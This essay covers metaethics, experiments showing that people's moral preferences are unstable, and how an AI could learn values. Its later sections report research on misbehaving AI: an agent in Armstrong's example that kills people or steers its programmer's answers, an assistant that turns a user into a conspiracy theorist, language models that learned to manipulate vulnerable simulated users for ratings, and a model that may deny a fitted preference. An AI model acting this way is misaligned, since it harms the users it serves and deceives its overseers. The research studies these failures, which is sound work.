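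A visitor from Earth says it is right to break a promise to save two lives, and her host says it isn't. If "right" as each of them uses it refers to whatever governs that use, both are correct and they don't disagree, just as "2 + 3 is 5" doesn't conflict with "2 × 3 is 6". We accept this result for "water" on Putnam's planet, but Horgan and Timmons argued that we don't accept it for "right", because the visitor and her host seem to be arguing about the same thing.

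They were attacking theories on which a moral word refers to whatever property regulates its use. *Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth* (Holland, 2001) applied the case to dispositional theories, and it closely fits Yudkowsky's view too. If "right" means one function when the visitor says it and another when her host does, they don't contradict each other.

Yudkowsky accepts this consequence for very alien minds. He thinks the paperclip maximiser isn't asking what is right, so it doesn't disagree with us about the answer. Some readers concluded that his position was what philosophers usually call moral relativism or anti-realism. Others pointed out that on this view we can still condemn the paperclip maximiser without qualification. Both sides are partly right, because its actions are terrible when we ask what is right, but it makes no mistake by ignoring that question.

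For humans, the natural reply is that we share most of our evolutionary history and much of our culture, so our questions may be nearly the same. Two people who argue about promises could then be giving different answers to the same question. They can't inspect their questions to rule this out, so it makes sense for them to keep arguing. Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would all end up wanting the same things, which would remove the difficulty altogether.

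But Yudkowsky concedes that moral argument may not lead everyone to the same values, or even lead one person to a unique set. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes this as a recurring problem for dispositional theories, which must explain what counts as a value if people's responses never converge. One option is to conclude that nothing counts as a value. Smith notes that someone can accept a dispositional theory of what "right" means and still deny that anything is right.

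Another reply locates the disagreement in people's attitudes rather than in the meanings of their words. If the visitor wants to break the promise and her host wants to keep it, they can't both get their way, and the philosopher Charles Stevenson called this a disagreement in attitude. *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law* tries to explain persistent disagreements with a theory in which the value a word refers to depends on both context and people's dispositions. A clash of attitudes explains why the visitor and her host keep arguing, but not why each thinks the other has said something false. Yudkowsky therefore has to treat that impression as an error whenever two people are asking different questions.

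### Errors in the starting point

Arbital suggests that if ancient Greeks had built a superintelligent machine, they would have told it to promote personal virtues, perhaps including a glorious death in battle. People a million years from now may think as badly of our instructions as we do of the Greeks'. A view that starts from what we value today therefore seems to preserve our errors.

Yudkowsky replies that the question stays fixed while the answers improve. The Greeks knew that people sometimes change their minds. A machine that worked out what the Greeks would value after learning more and hearing more arguments might not have sent anyone into battle. Yudkowsky proposed such a machine in 2004. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) defends having a system discover what goals we would want it to have on reflection, instead of programming a particular moral theory into it.

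How much this helps depends on the person's starting point. If a slaveholder would give up slavery after really imagining a slave's life, then slavery was already wrong by his own moral question. Another slaveholder might defend slavery after any amount of information and argument. We can call him wrong, since we use "wrong" to refer to our own moral question, but on Yudkowsky's view he makes no mistake about his.

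The readers argued over a similar case. One of them, Tom McCabe, imagined that powerful beings had reprogrammed everybody, including the victims, to like murder. The question was whether a machine that serves human morality should follow the old preferences or the new ones. Another reader wanted everyone changed back, and refused to take seriously the moral arguments of people who love murder. McCabe replied that a traveller from 1800 might likewise refuse to listen to arguments against slavery.

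Yudkowsky can distinguish reprogramming from the case against slavery, because only the latter is an argument. But a person's starting point determines what counts as an argument, and some starting points rule out change, such as those of the religious fundamentalists he considers, who insist that their values include never changing. He held that factual arguments can always legitimately change a person's values, but acknowledged that this was a moral judgement, which a fundamentalist with a different question need not share.

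People who reject fixed moral facts altogether have a related problem. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, considers someone who would rather trust her intuitions than fit them into a system, and the objection that slaveholders could have said the same. He adds that anti-realists haven't yet explained what it would mean for the slaveholders' policy to be wrong if morality is just what people decide to do. Yudkowsky can explain why the first slaveholder is wrong, because that slaveholder's policy conflicts with his own question, but for the second Yudkowsky can appeal only to our question.

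Yudkowsky fixes the meaning of "right" for each person at a particular moment, so the choice of moment matters as well. Before you take the murder pill, you can truly say that it won't make murder right. Afterwards your brain may be working on a new question, and you may be just as correct in calling murder right in that new sense. Most changes are less clear-cut. A woman who has become more or less religious over ten years may wonder whether she has learned something or gone wrong. She can only ask this using what "right" means to her now, and the change she is asking about helped to shape that meaning.

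## Moral preference as a revisable report

A woman who asks whether ten years of religious change taught her something or led her astray assumes that the question has an answer. On the rival view, she has opinions about particular cases, some general principles, and a habit of adjusting each to fit the other, but no settled function behind her moral judgements. A model of her moral preference should therefore contain only what she currently endorses and how she revises it.

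She can still get the facts wrong, contradict herself, or endorse something she would drop after a minute's thought. The view is only that no correct answer exists before she has done the thinking. One reason to accept it is that a brain needs some way to answer moral questions when they come up, but has no obvious need for a function that already ranks every possible world. The view also avoids Kripke's puzzle, because nobody has to say which hidden function her brain computes.

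### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives the best-known account of how such revision should work. A person starts with her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is calm and informed and has nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that would imply them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she may change either one. When her principles and judgements agree, she has reached what Rawls calls reflective equilibrium, which lasts until a new case or argument disturbs it.

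Suppose someone believes that one should always save the greater number. But she also judges that a surgeon must not kill a healthy visitor to get organs for five patients, so she might restrict her principle to forbid using one person's body to save others. She then tests this on a runaway tram that will kill five people unless she diverts it towards one. The restricted principle lets her divert it, since she isn't using anyone's body. She keeps the principle if that seems right to her and revises again if it doesn't. In what Rawls later called wide reflective equilibrium, she must also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, not just make her initial opinions consistent.

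Some philosophers treat this procedure as a method of discovery, in which a person fits principles to judgements as a scientist fits theories to observations. Constructivists hold that the procedure makes the result correct. Rawls moved towards this reading in lectures he published in 1980. Sharon Street has since defended a version in which a claim about what a person has reason to do is true if it follows from that person's own evaluative standpoint.

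Street's version is close to Yudkowsky's, since both begin with the person's own values. They differ when the same starting values can lead to different conclusions, as when a woman's final view of animals depends on which of two arguments she hears first. On Yudkowsky's account, her question about animals may then have no definite answer. A constructivist who treats moral preference as revisable can say that whichever equilibrium she reaches is her moral preference, and that neither would be a mistake.

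Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium only makes a person's opinions consistent, so if her considered judgements are prejudices, she ends up with consistent prejudices. Defenders reply that she has nothing else to start from, and that wide reflective equilibrium exposes her to the best arguments against her prejudices. But this doesn't help with the slaveholder whom no argument persuades, and constructivists have no better answer to him than Yudkowsky has.

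### Answers that depend on the question

Many psychologists think people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. The classic evidence is an experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, published in 1971. One of their bets gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets have almost equal expected values, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 students who considered several such pairs, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

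No single utility function fits both answers, if people prefer more money to less. The choice implies that the safer bet has the higher utility, but the prices imply the opposite. A common explanation is that people asked to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but reproduced it.

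Moral judgements can also reverse when the question is asked differently. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies, with 719 participants, that compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. Participants judged the direct killing to be worse when they rated the acts separately, but better when they compared them side by side. They also favoured the direct killing more often in a matching task, where people typically fill in a number that would make two options equal, than when they chose between the acts.

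In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly change a person's answer and see whether she notices. The first such experiment asked people which of two faces they found more attractive and then, in three of 15 trials, handed them the picture of the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

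Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the method to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated current issues in Swedish politics, such as whether the state should forbid large-scale surveillance of e-mail. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant turned the page, exposing the opposite statements underneath. If she had agreed that the state should forbid surveillance, the sheet now showed her agreeing that the state should permit it. The experimenter then asked her to read out and explain three of her answers, two of which now had the opposite meaning.

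Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, even counting those who only said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Of all participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. The average accepted reversal moved a rating by 4.4 points, so the opinions were not weak. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and placed them on the same scale. Their placements had a correlation of 0.71 with the false ratings.

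Other groups have repeated the basic finding, and *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes it as replicated in a variety of domains. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, including all three researchers from the Swedish study, tested it in New York before the 2016 presidential election. Participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, and the experimenters secretly moved many of the ratings towards the middle. Participants corrected only 12% of the altered ratings they discussed, and 94% went on to justify their supposedly open-minded overall score. In a second experiment, with 498 people online, Clinton and Trump supporters accepted the changes at nearly the same rate.

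### What unstable answers show

These experiments refute a simple model in which a person's moral preference is a stored attitude that she reads off whenever someone asks. They don't rule out something stable beneath her answers. She might have poor access to a utility function that never changes, just as a faulty thermometer gives varying readings of a constant temperature.

Some results suggest that people do have moral preferences for their answers to report. Participants in the Swedish study were more likely to correct a reversal if they had given a strong rating, although they still missed 31% of the reversals of the most extreme ratings. In New York, people who had just explained their open-mindedness judged the candidates' competence much as the control group did. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2012), in *Preference Change through Choice*, accept that no psychological trick could talk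 anyone into choosing a death sentence. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and kept quiet, though Hall and colleagues doubt it because those who missed the swaps seemed surprised and curious when they learned of them.

Other results fit the constructivist's picture better. Strandberg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who had accepted false feedback on their political attitudes still leaned towards it a week later. If the original attitude had stayed intact, we might expect it to have returned by then. Hall takes a moderate position, telling Scientific American that people do hold attitudes but that standard surveys are bad at capturing their complexity.

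On the revisable-report view, not everything people say in these experiments has to count as their moral preference. A person who defends a forged answer hasn't weighed cases against principles, and she may take back what she said once she learns that the answer was forged. But the experiments still raise a problem for reflective equilibrium, because her arguments are supposed to test her judgements, and here they supported whichever judgement she believed was hers. If she had gone on reasoning from the forged answer, she might have reached a different equilibrium without feeling that anything had gone wrong.

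### Reports as noisy evidence

A position between the two views is that a person may have a utility function that doesn't change with her answers, while her answers are noisy evidence about what it is. An observer can then keep a probability for each candidate function and update it with Bayes' theorem.

Suppose a voter has one of two functions. The privacy function gives 1 to futures without mass surveillance of e-mail and 0 to futures with it, and the security function does the reverse. An observer starts by thinking them equally likely. He also believes that people with the privacy function say "forbid it" 80% of the time, and that people with the security function say it 30% of the time, because some misread the question or answer in a hurry. If the voter says "forbid it", then

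P(privacy | "forbid") = (0.5·0.8) / (0.5·0.8 + 0.5·0.3) = 0.4/0.55 ≈ 0.73

By the voter's own values, the expected utility of forbidding surveillance is now 0.73, and that of permitting it is 0.27. Her answer matters, but it doesn't settle the question.

This method can also account for how the observer got an answer. Suppose an experimenter now swaps the sheet and the voter defends permitting surveillance. An observer who took this as an ordinary second answer would give it a probability of 0.2 under the privacy function and 0.7 under the security function, and would lower his estimate for the privacy function from 0.73 to 0.43. An observer who knows about the swap might think that people with the privacy function defend the forged answer half the time and people with the security function defend it 90% of the time. He would lower his estimate only to 0.60.

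All of this depends on estimates of how often people misreport their values, and those estimates are hard to justify. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate what an agent wants from the mistakes it makes in pursuing it, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. An observer who assumes that the voter always says the opposite of what she wants can fit her answers as well as one who takes them at face value. Any observer therefore needs assumptions about human error that don't come from her answers.

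A constructivist can add a third hypothesis, that the voter has no utility function on this subject and her answer depends on the wording. The observer can assign this a probability too. If her answers change with the wording on one topic but not on another, he should conclude that she has settled values about the second topic and perhaps none about the first. Each of the two views may then be right about different parts of one person's morality.

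Researchers have fitted utilities to language models' answers in much the same way. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) took 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They assumed that each outcome x has a utility that varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so that the model prefers x to y with probability Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. By its fitted utilities, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked outright. The researchers also translated the questions, rephrased them and relabelled the options for GPT-4o and a smaller version, and the fitted utilities changed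 little. But the models still faced a forced choice between two outcomes in these checks, whereas the reversals in human preferences come from changing the task. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) separately found that language models' answers to surveys of cultural values varied greatly with the format of the questions.

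### When the answer becomes the goal

An agent that serves someone can treat her answers as evidence about her values or as what makes something valuable, and the difference matters greatly. The machine that altered its programmer's wants is an extreme case of the second. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows that the problem arises even for an agent that only asks questions.

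His agent doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and assigns each a probability of 0.5. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer first. Like Dewey's value learner, it judges each future by the values it will have in that future, so it avoids the mistake that would make the sandwich drone guess instead of asking.

Now suppose the agent can already predict that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes, bake one and get a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split, and causing three deaths is worth 0.5·0 + 0.5·3 = 1.5. So it kills three people without asking. If cakes were the easier option, it would ask, and would give up some utility to make sure somebody said "cake". Armstrong notes that a clever agent could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or begin with hypothetical cases that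 push them towards one answer. The reversals in people's judgements about killing one to save many suggest that this could work.

The agent goes wrong because it knows which way its values will move but hasn't moved them yet. Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. It requires that, for every action, the probability that a given utility function is correct now equal its average probability over the possible outcomes of the action. The agent in the example breaks the rule because its probability for cake is 0.5 now and will certainly be 1 if it asks. Under the rule, it would already be sure of cake and would bake one whether or not it asked.

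Armstrong also requires the rule's equality to hold given any fact, such as the fact that cakes are easy, because the simple rule can still leave the agent with a reason to avoid information. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It will make the easier one, which has a 0.5 chance of being right, for an expected utility of 0.5·3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the harder option is right, it can get only 1, so it would rather not hear this. The simple rule still holds in this case because the probability of cake is 0.5 throughout.

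As with the sandwich drone, an agent meets these conditions if it treats answers as evidence about a function that is already fixed and learns nothing about that function from its own actions. The agent has a motive to steer the answer when the answer itself determines which function is correct, since its actions then help determine what it should have done.

Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that meets the conditions in general, so he also described one that is indifferent to changes in its values. When it receives a signal to switch from utility function u to v, it adds a constant to v that cancels the difference in expected utility. If it expects a utility of 10 under u without the switch and 50 under v after it, its new utility function is v − 50 + 10, which has an expected value of 10. It therefore gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch. But before the switch, it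 would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values, and it has no incentive to learn what its values should be.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to remain uncertain about what people want, so that the machines have a reason to ask. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, object that people sometimes want things that aren't good, and that a machine should consider which ends there is reason to pursue. This objection needs care on the constructivist view, because all reasons may come from somebody's standpoint. A machine could still help a person revise her ends, but it would then be influencing the answers it is supposed to learn from.

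### When the values themselves change

Sometimes an answer changes because the person has changed. Psychologists long thought they could show this by asking people to rate some items, choose between two that they had rated alike, and rate them again. The chosen item usually went up. But the person may have liked that item slightly more all along, and both the choice and the second rating may reflect this. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* combines 43 studies that avoid this flaw, with 2,191 participants, and still finds an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. *Does choice change preferences* reports a large online experiment with monetary lotteries that found no effect. Perhaps choosing changes preferences less when people can compare the options in money.

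If a person's utility function can change, someone who acts for her has to decide which version to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using the example of Bob, whose computer assistant can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and by his original values each showing is worth −100. The first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new values each showing is worth 100. Suppose that the assistant shows him conspiracy theories ten times, and that doing nothing is worth 0 by either set of values. If each showing is valued as Bob sees it at the time, the ten showings are worth −100 + 9·100 = 800 in total. They are worth −1,000 by his original values and 1,000 by his final values.

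Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing among such evaluations:

| Whose evaluation counts | What happens to Bob | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | The assistant converts him if it has more than two steps | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Bob at the end | The assistant converts him, even with a single step | Ignores everything he wanted earlier |
| Bob at the start | The assistant leaves him alone | Preserves his initial values even if they are bad |
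| Bob as he would have become without the assistant | The assistant leaves him alone | Can't help him develop better values than he would have reached anyway |
| Bob at each moment, with no influence on his values allowed | The assistant leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Bob now, ignoring later steps | The assistant leaves him alone | Still permits quick influence, such as clickbait |
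| One version of Bob that somebody has picked as correct | It depends on the version | Somebody has to pick |
| Every Bob who could exist, each with a veto | The assistant leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Serving Bob's original values is unsafe if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant starts, because the assistant will keep him one and convert him again if he recovers. Serving someone's original values can also lead them to abandon those values. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, even though by then he would rate every further step at −10.

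Bob's numbers don't determine which rule is right. If the same numbers described a reluctant student whose teacher introduces him to music he comes to love, many people would think that the later self should count. Carroll and colleagues conclude that somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, and that the structure of the problem may not settle the question. Theorists who, like Yudkowsky, want to use a person's extrapolated values have already made that judgement by picking one version of the person's values as correct.

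Pettigrew's proposal to weigh a person's selves together would also apply to Bob. If his conspiracy-minded self has weight w and his original self has weight 1 − w, converting him for ten steps is worth 1,000w − 1,000(1 − w), which is positive when w is above 0.5. This method always gives an answer, unlike a rule that lets every possible self veto a change. But the answer depends on comparing the two selves' utilities, and the scale of a utility function is a convention. If we triple the conspiracy-minded self's utilities, the threshold for w falls from 0.5 to 0.25, even though that self still ranks every option the same way. The weights and the scale both need a justification that expected utility theory doesn't provide.

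Pettigrew was also writing about people who choose for themselves. A woman deciding whether to adopt is weighing her own future selves, and she may take risks with them that an outsider shouldn't take for her. An assistant that benefits from Bob's later approval also has a conflict of interest. In further experiments from 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and some models learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally.

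Many people would say that the self who counts is the true one. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, about 800 participants read about characters who had changed for the better, for the worse or in morally neutral ways. Participants were most likely to say that a change revealed a character's true self when it was morally good. If people judge the religious woman the same way, believers will tend to see her true self in her conversion, and atheists in her loss of faith.
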